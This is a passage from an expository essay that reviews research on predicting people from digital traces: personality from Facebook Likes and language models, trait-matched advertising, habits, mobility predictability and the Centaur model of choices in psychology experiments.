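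Youyou and colleagues therefore also tested the trait scores against facts about people's lives. The computer's scores predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' ratings did, and for some outcomes better than the volunteers' own questionnaire scores. But Likes carry information about much more than personality. In the 2013 data, fans of Hello Kitty tended to be high in openness, but they were also more likely to be Democrats and were slightly younger than average. An openness score built from such Likes also carries some information about politics, so it can predict political attitudes better than the questionnaire does without being a better measure of openness.

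The 2015 study's predictions were also more accurate than usual. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, which found average correlations between digital traces and the Big Five traits ranging from .29 for agreeableness to .40 for extraversion. Adding demographic information improved the predictions for some traits.

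### Whether a trait summarises reasons

The computer in these studies was a shortcut predictor. Some Likes reflect what a person sees as worth doing, and someone may like a page about volunteering because helping strangers matters to her. But the regression calculated the weight for that page the same way as for any other. The Cambridge release lists volunteering, Ferrari and Usain Bolt among the marks of a calm, relaxed person.

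The computer also predicted a trait rather than a choice. Someone who knows that a woman scores high on extraversion still has to predict whether she will go to a particular party on Friday, when she has a cold and her former husband will be there. But if a trait score summarized her reasons, a computer that predicted the score would have learned something about those reasons indirectly. Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues (2018) write in *Latent human traits in the language of social media* that such characteristics both describe and explain how people think, feel and behave, which is a common view in personality psychology.

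The questionnaires give this view only limited support. Many items cover what people usually do, others cover what they usually feel, and a few, such as items about sympathy for others, come close to covering what they care about. The score is the sum of all the answers. Suppose two women pay every bill on the day it arrives, one because she hates owing money and the other because she fears the late fee. Both can truthfully give the same answers about being prompt and orderly. If the company abolishes the late fee, the second woman may start to put the bills aside, but no one could have predicted this from her conscientiousness score.

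A trait can partly explain an action. Saying that a man arrived early because he is conscientious is like saying that a glass broke because it was fragile. It suggests that his early arrival was probably not a fluke and that he would do it again, but it does not identify his reason for it. Agreeableness, like generosity, comes closer to identifying a reason. Trait scores therefore mostly summarize behaviour and feeling, and roughly indicate the kinds of reasons that tend to move a person.

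### Language models as judges of personality

Researchers have since moved from Likes to what people write and say. A user may explain in a post why she left her job, which gives a language model information about her reasons that a regression on Likes lacks. In a *zero-shot* test, researchers give the model someone's text and ask it for trait scores without providing scored examples. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reviews two such tests. Peters and Matz gave Facebook posts to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the models' scores correlated .29 to .33 with self-reports. Piastra and Catellani, in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, found correlations of about .25 to .40 for written text. They also collected the model's confidence in its scores, which was a poor guide to their accuracy.

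Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, examined how consistent such judgements are. They gave two years of Facebook activity from 1,214 Italian users, mostly young women, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and requested every rating ten times. The averages of ten ratings were almost perfectly repeatable. The two models also agreed with each other far more than they agreed with the users:

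| Trait | Correlation between the two models | Correlation of combined ratings with self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .83 | .27 |
| Agreeableness | .76 | .24 |
| Conscientiousness | .64 | .23 |
| Neuroticism | .58 | .18 |
| Openness | .79 | .31 |

Some of the disagreement with users comes from the questionnaire, which had only two items per trait. Its internal consistency, a measure of how well the answers to those items go together, was just .32 for agreeableness. A standard correction for this noise divides the correlation by the square root of the consistency, which would raise .24 to about .42. For extraversion, where the consistency was .70, the same correction raises .27 only to .32. Noise in the questionnaire therefore cannot explain why two models that correlate .83 with each other differ so much from users' views of themselves. The models may share assumptions about what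 sort of person posts about parties, or users may present themselves differently on Facebook than in a questionnaire. Marengo and colleagues also removed the effects of age and sex from these correlations, so merely detecting that a user was a young woman would not improve a model's result. Many studies report less, and *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) found that several earlier papers gave no information about how trait scores were distributed or about the texts the models received, which makes their accuracy hard to interpret.

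The results are better when people speak or write specifically for the assessment. Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, gave language models people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with self-reports about as well as, or better than, ratings by people who knew the participants. For symptoms of mental disorder, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* found an average correlation of .42 between language models' ratings and self-reports, close to the .43 to .45 that earlier research had found for friends, relatives and clinicians. A University of Michigan news release about the personality study, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, said that AI "will understand who you are". A more modest reading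 is that people who talk freely about their day are already describing themselves, and the models are good at turning one self-description into another.

Training on scored examples can raise accuracy considerably. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) used interviews with 518 people who had completed a ten-item personality questionnaire. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini gave weak and inconsistent results, whether they asked it directly for scores or told it to reason first about emotional tone and wording. They trained GPT-4.1 mini on four fifths of the transcripts with the scores attached and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, its predictions correlated .72 with conscientiousness and .63 with agreeableness. Openness remained hard to predict, and the results for extraversion changed noticeably between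 runs. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* likewise found that models given no scored examples did worst and that accuracy rose with customisation.

Accuracy improved when the model was given a few hundred examples of which transcripts go with which scores, but not when it was told to reason about the person. If the accuracy had come from working out why each person acts as they do, that instruction should have helped. The correlation of .72 is also uncertain because the test set contained only about 104 people. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about .61 to .80, even before allowing for the choice of the better run. And the interviews came from five studies, of firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults, with different questions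 in each. If these groups differed in average conscientiousness, a model could gain accuracy just by recognising which group a person belonged to.

A sharper experiment, like the one with the two professors, would change only the reasons people give in a transcript. If someone visits her mother every Sunday out of affection in one version and to protect her inheritance in the other, a judge that takes account of reasons should give her different scores for agreeableness.

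### Trait scores in advertising and advice

Advertisers have tried to use personality traits to change what people do. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three field experiments on Facebook that reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers could not give everyone a questionnaire, so they selected audiences by individual Likes typical of people high or low in extraversion or openness, and showed them adverts that either matched the trait or did not. Matched adverts drew up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

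Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook had not assigned users to adverts at random. An advertiser chooses an audience, but the platform then shows each advert to the members it predicts will respond. Suppose a quietly worded cosmetics advert gets its first clicks from women over forty. The platform may then show it to more women over forty, who might buy more cosmetics whatever the wording. Comparing two adverts then partly means comparing two groups of people. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and her co-authors agreed that such optimisation could threaten the validity of field studies. They thought it unlikely to explain their own results, because the same pattern had appeared in several studies with different methods. They recommended further tests with Facebook's newer tools for comparing adverts.

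Those tools may not settle the matter. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that a platform can assign adverts at random and still deliver each one to a different mix of users, because assignment and delivery are separate steps. In the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), the researchers advise advertisers to keep using such tests if they only want to predict which advert will do best on the same platform with the same settings. The tests are not enough to show that the match with personality caused the extra purchases. Matz and colleagues' reply makes a large artefact less likely, but their experiments remain suggestive evidence of this causal effect.

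In the experiments, a single Like picked out a group whose average extraversion or openness was unusual. It did not identify anyone's motivations, although Columbia Business School titled an article about the experiments *Just One Click Can Reveal Your Most Basic Motivations*. The people who wrote the adverts supplied the ideas about what would appeal to such a group. Their understanding of reasons may well have contributed to the sales, but it applied to extraverts in general, not to any particular customer.

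More clicks and purchases also don't show that the customers were better off. Kosinski and colleagues suggested in 2013 that insurers might emphasise security in advertisements to neurotic users and threats in advertisements to emotionally stable ones. Both messages are meant to sell the policy, whether or not the person needs insurance. Matz and colleagues acknowledged that trait-matched persuasion could help people live healthier and happier lives, or could exploit their weaknesses to get them to act against their own interests.

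The 2013 study included one measure closer to a person's good, a life-satisfaction questionnaire that 2,340 users completed. The predictions correlated .17 with their scores, the lowest figure for any scale in the study, and accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation. Kosinski and colleagues suggested that the answers partly reflected passing moods, whereas Likes build up over a long time.

*Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* used Youyou and colleagues' predictions to measure authenticity. It counted people as more authentic when their view of their own personality was closer to the personality predicted from their Facebook activity, and found that these people tended to be more satisfied with life. Youyou and colleagues had counted the same kind of gap between the two as the computer's error. The finding is an association across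 many users, so it does not establish that posting more authentically would make a given person happier.

In the Cambridge release, Youyou proposed that people might use such predictions when choosing careers or even romantic partners, and said that this "may well improve people's lives". To test this, researchers would have to follow people who took such advice and compare them with people who did not. They would also have to decide what counts as an improvement. A shy man might be comfortable in a job matched to his shyness, but on reflection might have preferred one that helped him get over it.

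## Habits and daily routines predicted from past behaviour

Trait scores summarise what someone does across many situations, so they predict behaviour in any one situation only roughly. A record of what the person did in the same situation before is often a better guide. A man who has bought a black coffee at eight every weekday for a year will probably buy one tomorrow, regardless of his openness score. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, write that most psychology students learn early that past behaviour is the best predictor of future behaviour, and also learn not to give this much weight. The psychologist Icek Ajzen had explained the reason, which is that saying a woman arrives on time because she tends to be punctual only repeats that she arrives on time.

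Ouellette and Wood thought that the record was more informative than this because part of it reflects habit. A *habit* is a response that a familiar context triggers, largely regardless of the current value of its result. The point about value draws on animal experiments that Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) describe in *The Pull of the Past*. At first a rat presses a lever because it wants the food. After long training it keeps pressing even when it is full or the experimenters have paired the food with a toxin.

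If a context triggers a response regardless of how much the person values the result, then knowing how much they value it today adds little to a forecast. The strength of the link between context and response matters more. Repetition builds that link, so counting past repetitions is a fairly direct way to measure a cause of the next one. But past behaviour can also predict well because people's reasons stay the same. A woman who has voted in six elections because she thinks it is her duty will have the same reason to vote in the seventh. A correlation between past and future behaviour therefore cannot by itself show whether the cause is habit or a stable reason.

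### Past behaviour against stated intention

Ouellette and Wood tried to separate the two in a meta-analysis of 64 studies. A typical study asked people, mostly aged 17 to 25, how often they had recently done something and whether they intended to do it again, then measured what they did a week or two later. In the theories behind these studies, people form intentions from their beliefs about the consequences of the act, other people's wishes and how hard the act would be, so intention is the closest thing in the data to a measure of a person's reasons. Across all the studies, intention correlated .54 with later behaviour and past behaviour correlated .39, so on average the students' rule was wrong.

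The results changed when Ouellette and Wood separated acts that people can perform daily or weekly in a stable setting from acts that come up once or twice a year in a changing one. They then predicted later behaviour from past behaviour and intention together. The weights below show how many standard deviations the forecast rises when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other stays fixed. The percentages are shares of the variation in later behaviour, calculated from the correlations in the same analysis.

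| | Frequent acts, stable settings | Rare acts, unstable settings |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Seat belts, church, drinking milk | Blood donation, voting, flu jabs |
| Weight of past behaviour | .45 | .12 |
| Weight of intention | .27 | .62 |
| Past behaviour alone | 41% | 14% |
| Intention alone | 35% | 45% |
| Both together | 45% | 46% |

For rare acts, past behaviour adds almost nothing to a prediction that already uses people's intentions. For frequent acts, past behaviour on its own predicts slightly better than intentions do. Intentions still predict frequent acts fairly well, partly because they correlate .70 with past behaviour, and Ouellette and Wood suspect that people often infer their intentions from what they usually do. *Habitual purchase and consumption* (Ji and Wood, 2007) quotes the psychologist Harry Triandis, who expected such a pattern in 1977. He thought that intention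 alone controls a new act and that habit takes over as the act becomes familiar.

The comparison has weaknesses. Most studies measured past and later behaviour with a single question each. A man who exaggerates his churchgoing in both surveys looks more consistent than he is. Frequent acts also nearly always had stable settings, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of stability. The columns for frequent and rare acts are based on only eight and six studies respectively, and the results of those studies varied more than chance would explain.

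### Stale popcorn

Unlike these surveys, an experiment can change the value of an act without changing the habit. Neal and colleagues gave 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn and a bottle of water before showing them fifteen minutes of film trailers. Half the boxes, chosen at random, held hour-old popcorn, and the rest held week-old popcorn. Another 60 people received the same popcorn in a campus meeting room, where they watched music videos. The researchers weighed the boxes before and after, and asked everyone how much they liked the popcorn and how often they ate popcorn at the cinema.

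People with strong popcorn habits rated the stale popcorn as poorly as the others did, but in the cinema they ate about 63 per cent of the box whether it was fresh or stale. In the meeting room, they ate about half as much stale popcorn as fresh. A second experiment, with 89 people, all in the cinema, used boxes with a handle so that some people had to hold the box in their usual eating hand and eat with the other. The table shows how much less people ate when the popcorn was stale, in percentage points of the box.

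| Popcorn habit | Cinema | Meeting room | Cinema, usual hand | Cinema, other hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 | 11 | 12 | 0 |
| Moderate | 20 | 17 | 1 | 6 |
| Strong | 10 | 23 | −9 (ate more) | 13 |

In the first experiment, the strong-habit group's drop of 10 points in the cinema was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the sample was too small to rule out a true drop of 20. The finding is therefore better described as a weaker response to staleness than as no response. The interaction between habit, setting and freshness was statistically significant in both experiments, though not by a wide margin. Participants with weak habits who ate with their non-dominant hand showed no drop, which does not fit the prediction. Neal and colleagues attribute this to the group eating so little that its consumption could not fall much further.

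In a pilot study, 17 of 22 people said they ate popcorn at the cinema because it tasted good. A predictor that relied on this reason would have predicted that habitual eaters would leave the stale popcorn, and in the cinema it would mostly have been wrong. Neal, Wood and Drolet (2013) suggest that people may mistake a response their surroundings brought to mind for their own choice or intention. If so, a model based on people's stated reasons can be less accurate than a count of what they did before.

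In Meehl's broken leg case, knowing something that the table left out improved the forecast. Here, knowing that the popcorn is stale misleads a forecaster who overestimates how much staleness matters, although the same knowledge is useful again in the meeting room. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) discuss a professor who walks towards the door he has used for years, although he knows that builders have closed it. When he notices his mistake, he turns towards another door. His past walks predict the first part of his route, but predicting the second part requires knowing that he is trying to reach his office.

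### Gym visits and hand-washing

The surveys and the popcorn experiments both relied on people's own reports of how often they did something. Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?*, used electronic records instead. A gym chain supplied over 12 million observations of whether members came in, and a company that monitors hospital hygiene supplied over 40 million observations, collected through radio badges, of whether staff washed their hands. According to Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*, the records covered more than 30,000 gym members over four years and more than 3,000 hospital workers over nearly 100 shifts.

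The researchers fitted a separate model to each person using LASSO, the method that Youyou and colleagues applied to Facebook Likes. This identified which circumstances, such as the day of the week or the time since the last visit, best predicted whether that person would act. They then tracked how predictable each person became, and counted the habit as formed when that predictability levelled off. This took about six months on average for the gym and a few weeks for hand-washing. The time since the last visit was an important predictor for 76 per cent of gym members, and 69 per cent tended to come on the same days of the week, but the time of day did not help predict visits.

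The method measures how predictable people are, which is not quite the same as how habitual they are. A woman who comes on Mondays and Tuesdays because her favourite class runs then will be as predictable to the model as someone who comes without thinking. The supplement to the study, *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data*, acknowledges that the records contain no measure of automaticity and that what it calls habits need not be automatic. The researchers also assumed a start date for the hand-washing habit. They treated the arrival of staff badges as a shock after which the habit had to form again, although many of the staff must have washed their hands for years before then.

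Testing sensitivity to rewards would help separate the two, but the results conflict. Members who were more predictable responded less to a programme that rewarded people for coming to the gym, which the researchers interpret as a sign of habit. Other explanations are possible, since someone who already comes four times a week has less room to come more often, and someone who almost never comes is also easy to predict. The programme also raised the reward for going, whereas the classic test lowers it. In the supplement, the researchers examine changes in reward that they expected to matter in ordinary life, and report no evidence that habits made people insensitive to them. They add that laboratory experiments have not reliably reproduced this insensitivity in humans either, and they rank the popcorn study among the best demonstrations of it. The evidence that people's habits are insensitive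 to the value of their results is therefore fairly limited.

Predictions of regular behaviour can also be wrong. *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems* reports that the best models of habit strength predicted toothbrushing with 70 to 78 per cent accuracy. Those models had no information about whether a person was exhausted and went straight to bed. Their accuracy is hard to judge without a baseline. For somebody who brushes on three evenings out of four, always predicting brushing would be right 75 per cent of the time.

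### The 93 per cent limit

Mobile phone records cover a whole daily routine rather than a single act. Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) used three months of these records in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* to estimate how well any algorithm could predict a person's location an hour ahead. The operator recorded the nearest mast each time someone used a phone. The researchers selected 50,000 users who called often and visited more than two places.

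They began with *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a person is at place j with probability pⱼ, and nothing else is known, the entropy is

−Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ.

When Song and colleagues counted only how many places a user visited, the typical entropy was about 6 bits, which is the uncertainty of a choice between 64 equally likely places. It fell to 0.8 bits when they took account of how often and in what order the user visited them, equivalent to a choice between 2^0.8, or about 1.7, equally likely places.

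*Fano's inequality* turns entropy into a limit on accuracy. Suppose an algorithm that knows a woman's past movements names her next location correctly with probability Π, and let S be the entropy that remains once her past is known. Anyone who wants to find out where she really is can proceed in two steps. Learning whether the algorithm is right supplies at most

H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π)

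bits. If the algorithm is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − Π, she is at one of the other N − 1 places, and learning which one supplies at most log₂(N − 1) bits. The two steps together remove all the uncertainty, so

S ≤ H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1).

For any algorithm that does better than picking a place at random, the right-hand side falls as Π rises, so the highest possible accuracy is the value of Π at which the two sides are equal.

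If a woman moves between 10 places with an entropy of 0.79 bits, the limit on predicting her location is about 90 per cent. At Π = 0.90, H(Π) is 0.469 and the second term is 0.1 × log₂ 9 = 0.317, which add up to 0.786. An accuracy of 95 per cent would allow only 0.445 bits of uncertainty, less than her 0.79. With 64 places and 0.8 bits, the same calculation gives about 93 per cent, the figure for which the study is known. Most users' limits were close to that figure, and none was below 80 per cent. People who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres had much the same limit as people who stayed within ten kilometres.

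The 93 per cent is an upper limit, and Song and colleagues did not build an algorithm to reach it. They found users at their most usual place for the hour and day of the week about 70 per cent of the time, with a rise to about 90 per cent at night and dips at lunchtime and in the early evening. The 70 per cent figure is slightly inflated because the researchers identified each usual place from the same records they used to score it. Those records were also sparse. A typical user's location was unknown in about 70 per cent of hours, so each hour of the week was observed in roughly four of the thirteen weeks. The gaps affect the upper limit too, because the researchers had to estimate entropy by extrapolation, a method they checked on 100 people with complete hourly records.

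Simple algorithms have come close to such limits elsewhere. Lu, Wetter and colleagues studied 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire in *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility* and found a limit of 88 per cent for predicting their locations. Markov chains, which use only the last place or the last few places a person visited, were right 87 per cent of the time for stationary trajectories, whose statistical pattern stays the same over time, and 95 per cent for the rest. The 95 per cent figure exceeds the limit, probably because the entropy calculation behind the limit assumes a stable pattern.

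Much of this accuracy comes from people staying where they are. *From A to B* (2016) re-examines limits above 90 per cent using GPS traces from 604 people in Copenhagen. The objection to those limits is that they depend on how finely researchers divide up the day. Suppose a woman changes place four times a day. A rule that always predicts she will be where she was in the previous interval is right for 20 of 24 one-hour intervals, or 83 per cent, and for 140 of 144 ten-minute intervals, or 97 per cent. It misses all four moves in both cases. Masts that each cover about three square kilometres make people look even more settled, because a walk to a nearby shop may not register.

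The ceiling also applies only to predictors that know nothing except past locations. A husband who knows that his wife has a dentist's appointment at three is less uncertain about her afternoon, so his ceiling is higher. Song and colleagues observe that people's movements can look random to an outsider who does not know their motivations and schedule. Such an outsider cannot predict the remaining 7 per cent, but someone who knew the person's plans could predict some of it.

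### Whether a habit still has reasons behind it

Most of the people in the phone records presumably went to the same place every weekday morning because they worked there. They did not reconsider the job each day, but they would have stopped going if they had lost it. A routine can therefore be highly predictable from past behaviour and still depend on a reason.

Habits usually begin with reasons, since people first repeat an action because it gets them something they want. Ouellette and Wood add that intentions become more general with practice. A child learning to use a telephone thinks about holding the receiver to her ear, while an adult wants to stop the ringing and find out who is calling. A driver who fastens her seat belt without thinking may likewise do it for safety, in the sense that she would reconsider if a doctor told her that the strap was pressing on a fresh wound. Safety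 still affects what she does, whereas taste affects a habitual popcorn eater in the cinema much less than it once did. Taste explains how he got the habit, but it is hardly his reason for eating the next stale handful. He may have another reason, as habitual eaters were more inclined than others to describe eating popcorn in broad terms such as "part of the movie experience".

A predictor that relies on past behaviour therefore often benefits from reasons that it does not represent, much as Block's machine benefits from whatever theory its programmers used to write the replies. The record of past acts does not show which of those reasons still matter. *A pragmatic behavior-based habit index*, a study of adults with cystic fibrosis who inhale their medicine, notes that past behaviour predicts later behaviour but does not explain why a patient took the treatment or how that might change. People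 also repeat earlier choices in laboratory tasks, so a model can gain accuracy there in the same way.

Habit also makes it harder to infer what is good for people from what they do. On the simplest desire-based account of well-being, that inference depends on people wanting what they choose, and a man who keeps eating popcorn he rates as bad may hardly want it. A hedonist wouldn't see much good in the popcorn either. Similarly, when people click automatically online, their clicks may not show what they want.

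It is most doubtful that a habit reflects what a person endorses when the habit conflicts with an intention. Ouellette and Wood describe bad habits that persist after their results have lost their value, and others that bring a quick reward but undermine a long-term goal. Suppose a woman intends to eat a proper breakfast but buys a doughnut from the office vending machine every morning. Her record is a good basis for predicting that she will buy the doughnut. But her *endorsed preference*, the one she would stand by on reflection, may be for the breakfast, and if the machine is empty one morning, she may walk to a café and have it. If her intention repeatedly fails to change what she does, an accurate forecast from her history is some evidence that her behaviour does not express what she endorses.

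A person's intention does not settle what is good for her. She may resolve to work every Sunday and fail because she always has lunch with her sister, yet those lunches may be the best part of her week. Wood (2017), in *Habit in Personality and Social Psychology*, stresses that habits also help people reach long-term goals, and someone who exercises by habit does not have to persuade herself each time. Hand-washing by hospital staff mainly protects other people. All of these behaviours can be equally regular, so regularity cannot show whether the person would be better off keeping the habit or breaking it.

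## Centaur: a language model that predicts choices in psychology experiments

Unlike the gym and telephone records, records of psychology experiments usually show what people were trying to achieve, because researchers tell participants what to aim for and note what each of them saw before every choice. A predictor trained on such records could therefore use people's reasons, but it might also predict well just by continuing the pattern of their earlier choices.

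In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They gathered data from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices, and rewrote every session as text. Some participants chose between slot machines or gambles, and others sorted shapes into categories or took memory tests. Each text begins with the instructions and then describes, choice by choice, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next.

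Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with about 70 billion parameters (internal numbers) that had already been trained to predict the next word in ordinary writing. They kept these parameters fixed, added a much smaller set (0.15 per cent of the original number), and adjusted only the new ones to raise the probability that the model gave to participants' actual responses, not to the instructions. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues point out in *Cross-Centaur* (2026) that the data do not link the same person's responses across experiments. Centaur therefore learned how people in general behave, whereas other researchers give language models detailed data about one individual.

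### New people and new tasks

Before each choice, Centaur gives every option a probability. Its score is the *negative log-likelihood*,

−(1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ,

where T is the number of choices and pₜ is the probability that the model gave to the option the person actually chose at choice t. Lower scores are better, and a model that was always certain and always right would score 0. The unit is the nat. With two options, a model that always gives each of them a half scores ln 2, or 0.69, and with three equally likely options the figure is 1.10. Unlike the hit rate, this score takes account of confidence. A model that gave 90 per cent to the chosen option adds 0.11 nats for that choice, but one that gave it only 10 per cent adds 2.30.

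Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and with specialised models that psychologists had built for particular kinds of task. A typical specialised model for slot machines keeps an estimate of what each machine pays, raises or lowers it after every result, and favours the machine with the higher estimate. Such a model comes close to representing a reason, since the player counts a high payout in a machine's favour.

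| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A model with a score of 0.44 typically assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the option the person chose, while a score of 0.56 corresponds to 57 per cent. Centaur did better than the specialised models in every experiment but one.

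The other rows cover experiments outside the training data. In the *two-step task*, the player first picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet but sometimes to the other one. The player then picks an alien, who may hand over treasure. The new version only replaces the spaceships with magic carpets. Centaur's result on it shows that the model does not depend on the wording of the story, but the change gives players no new reason to choose differently, so patterns from the old version should still predict their choices. The task with a third slot machine is a greater change. The specialised model barely beat guessing there, but Binz and colleagues had fitted its parameters to a two-machine experiment.

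The comparison gave Centaur an advantage even in the familiar experiments. Binz and colleagues gave each specialised model one set of parameters for all participants. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, note that this puts such models at a disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to each person separately. Centaur also uses the same parameters for everyone, but its input includes everything the participant has done so far in the session, so it can adapt its predictions to that person.

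### Predicting a choice from the one before

Suppose a man chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, and on 80 per cent of rounds he picks the same one as last time. A predictor that always gives 80 per cent to his previous choice will score, on average,

−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50 nats,

compared with 0.69 for guessing. It needs no information about the machines, their payouts or what he is trying to do. Psychologists call this kind of link between successive choices *sequential dependence*.

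People also differ in how often they repeat their choices. Suppose half the participants repeat their last choice 90 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent. A model with one repetition rate for everybody does best at 70 per cent, and scores 0.61. A model that infers each person's group from their early choices scores 0.51 from then on. The difference of 0.10 nats is close to Centaur's average lead of 0.13 over the specialised models. Those models are less crude than the single-rate model, but a lead of that size could come from tracking how often each person repeats choices, without modelling the task any better.

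Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found evidence that much of Centaur's lead comes from sequential dependence. Centaur outperformed specialised models even when the text contained no task information. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were missing.

People often repeat a choice because they have a reason for it. Suppose a woman plays 100 rounds and keeps choosing machine A because it pays more often. After round 50 the two machines swap payout rates without warning, and in round 56 she moves to machine B and stays there. A predictor that always forecasts a repeat of her previous choice is right 98 times out of 99. It misses only her switch, which is the behaviour the experiment was designed to study.

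### Taking the task away

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed information from Centaur's input in the four tasks where it had predicted people best. In one condition they deleted the instructions but kept the account of the session. In another they deleted everything except the choices, leaving only a string of key presses. In a third they replaced the instructions with an instruction to always answer J. They compared Centaur's results with the original scores of the specialised models, which had full information about the task.

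Without the instructions, or with the misleading order, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. With only the key presses, it beat them on two. But on every task it did significantly better with the full text than under any of the manipulations, so it must have been using something that Liu and Ding removed or replaced. They suggest the full text may have helped because it resembled the training data.

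Deleting the instructions is a fairly mild test, since a reader told that a player won seven points and then three can guess that the aim is to win points. The result with key presses alone is more striking, because in two tasks Centaur predicted people's choices better from the sequence of keys than specialised models did from the information participants used to choose.

The misleading order is harder to interpret. Liu and Ding expected a model that understood it to answer J every time, but they scored Centaur on the choices of people who had never received that order. After a few rounds, the text describes someone who was told to press J but keeps pressing other keys, so the best forecast is that this person will keep disobeying. Centaur's forecast for the first choice, before any disobedience appeared in the text, would be better evidence of whether it took the order into account.

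Liu and Ding describe reliance on such cues as overfitting. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Ding compared it to a student learning tricks for guessing exam answers. But overfitting usually means that a model does badly on new cases, and Centaur did well on people whose data it was not trained on. If it uses a shortcut, it is using a real regularity in how people behave in these experiments. Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who took part in neither study, told Live Science that the test did not refute the wider programme of training models on human behaviour but had shifted the burden of proof.

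*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) provides the best evidence that such models use more than earlier choices. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, and several predicted new participants as well as their own reproduction of Centaur did. Then, in 27 experiments, they removed different parts of the text. One version kept the form of each sentence but replaced its content with a generic phrase, so that the text might record that a participant had seen an object and received feedback, but not which object or what feedback. This removed 75.7 per cent of the models' gain from training and made their predictions worse than chance. Shuffling the order of the trials made no difference in a task with independent trials, but it did where a participant's earlier responses had determined which trial came next.

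The 75.7 per cent probably overstates how much of the accuracy came from the content. A predictor with no useful information can match chance by giving every option the same probability, so doing worse than chance means that the masked texts misled the models, perhaps because nothing like them had appeared in training. Even so, the models probably would not have lost so much accuracy if they had relied only on earlier choices. The conflict with Liu and Ding's results may also be smaller than it looks, because they chose the tasks on which Centaur did best, and these may be the tasks in which one choice best predicts the next.

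Oh and Gobet also tested their models on 18 experiments that were not in the training data. Only three of the fourteen models beat the best language model without such training, whereas all fourteen had done so on familiar experiments. The larger models did better on unfamiliar experiments, so Centaur, which is several times larger than any of them, might do better still. But success on a handful of new tasks is much weaker than success across the wide range of changes for which Richens and Everitt's theorem would require a causal model.

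### Predicting a participant and playing as one

In the usual test, the text always contains the participant's real earlier choices, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect the next one. Namazova and colleagues also had Centaur play by itself, adding its own choices and their results to the text. A "same again" rule can do well on the usual test, but when it plays alone it tends to stay with its first machine, even if that machine's rewards are low.

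One of their tasks used two slot machines that paid out 80 and 20 per cent of the time and swapped rates after round 50. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone it responded only weakly to the swap. In some runs it never changed machine, and in others it moved between them roughly at random. Llama's own play was closer to the expected pattern. But the choices in this comparison came from a simulated learner, so the result is only indirect evidence about people.

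In the *horizon task*, 31 participants first had to try two slot machines in a fixed order and then made either one free choice or six. People are more willing to try the machine that looks worse when they have six choices left, and their reason is that they can use what they learn in later choices. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur predicted these participants about as well as a specialised model, but when it played the task itself, it did not show this effect of having more choices left.

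Binz and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about the same task. In their simulations, Centaur scored about as many points as people (54.1 compared with 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Namazova and colleagues examined how often Centaur picked the better machine as the rounds went by. A player can match people's average score and overall amount of exploration without exploring more when it has more rounds left.

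Another comparison used a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data. Players have to discover from feedback whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. The specialised model beat Centaur both at predicting people's choices and at playing like them. Centaur kept using old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do.

### Prediction without a theory

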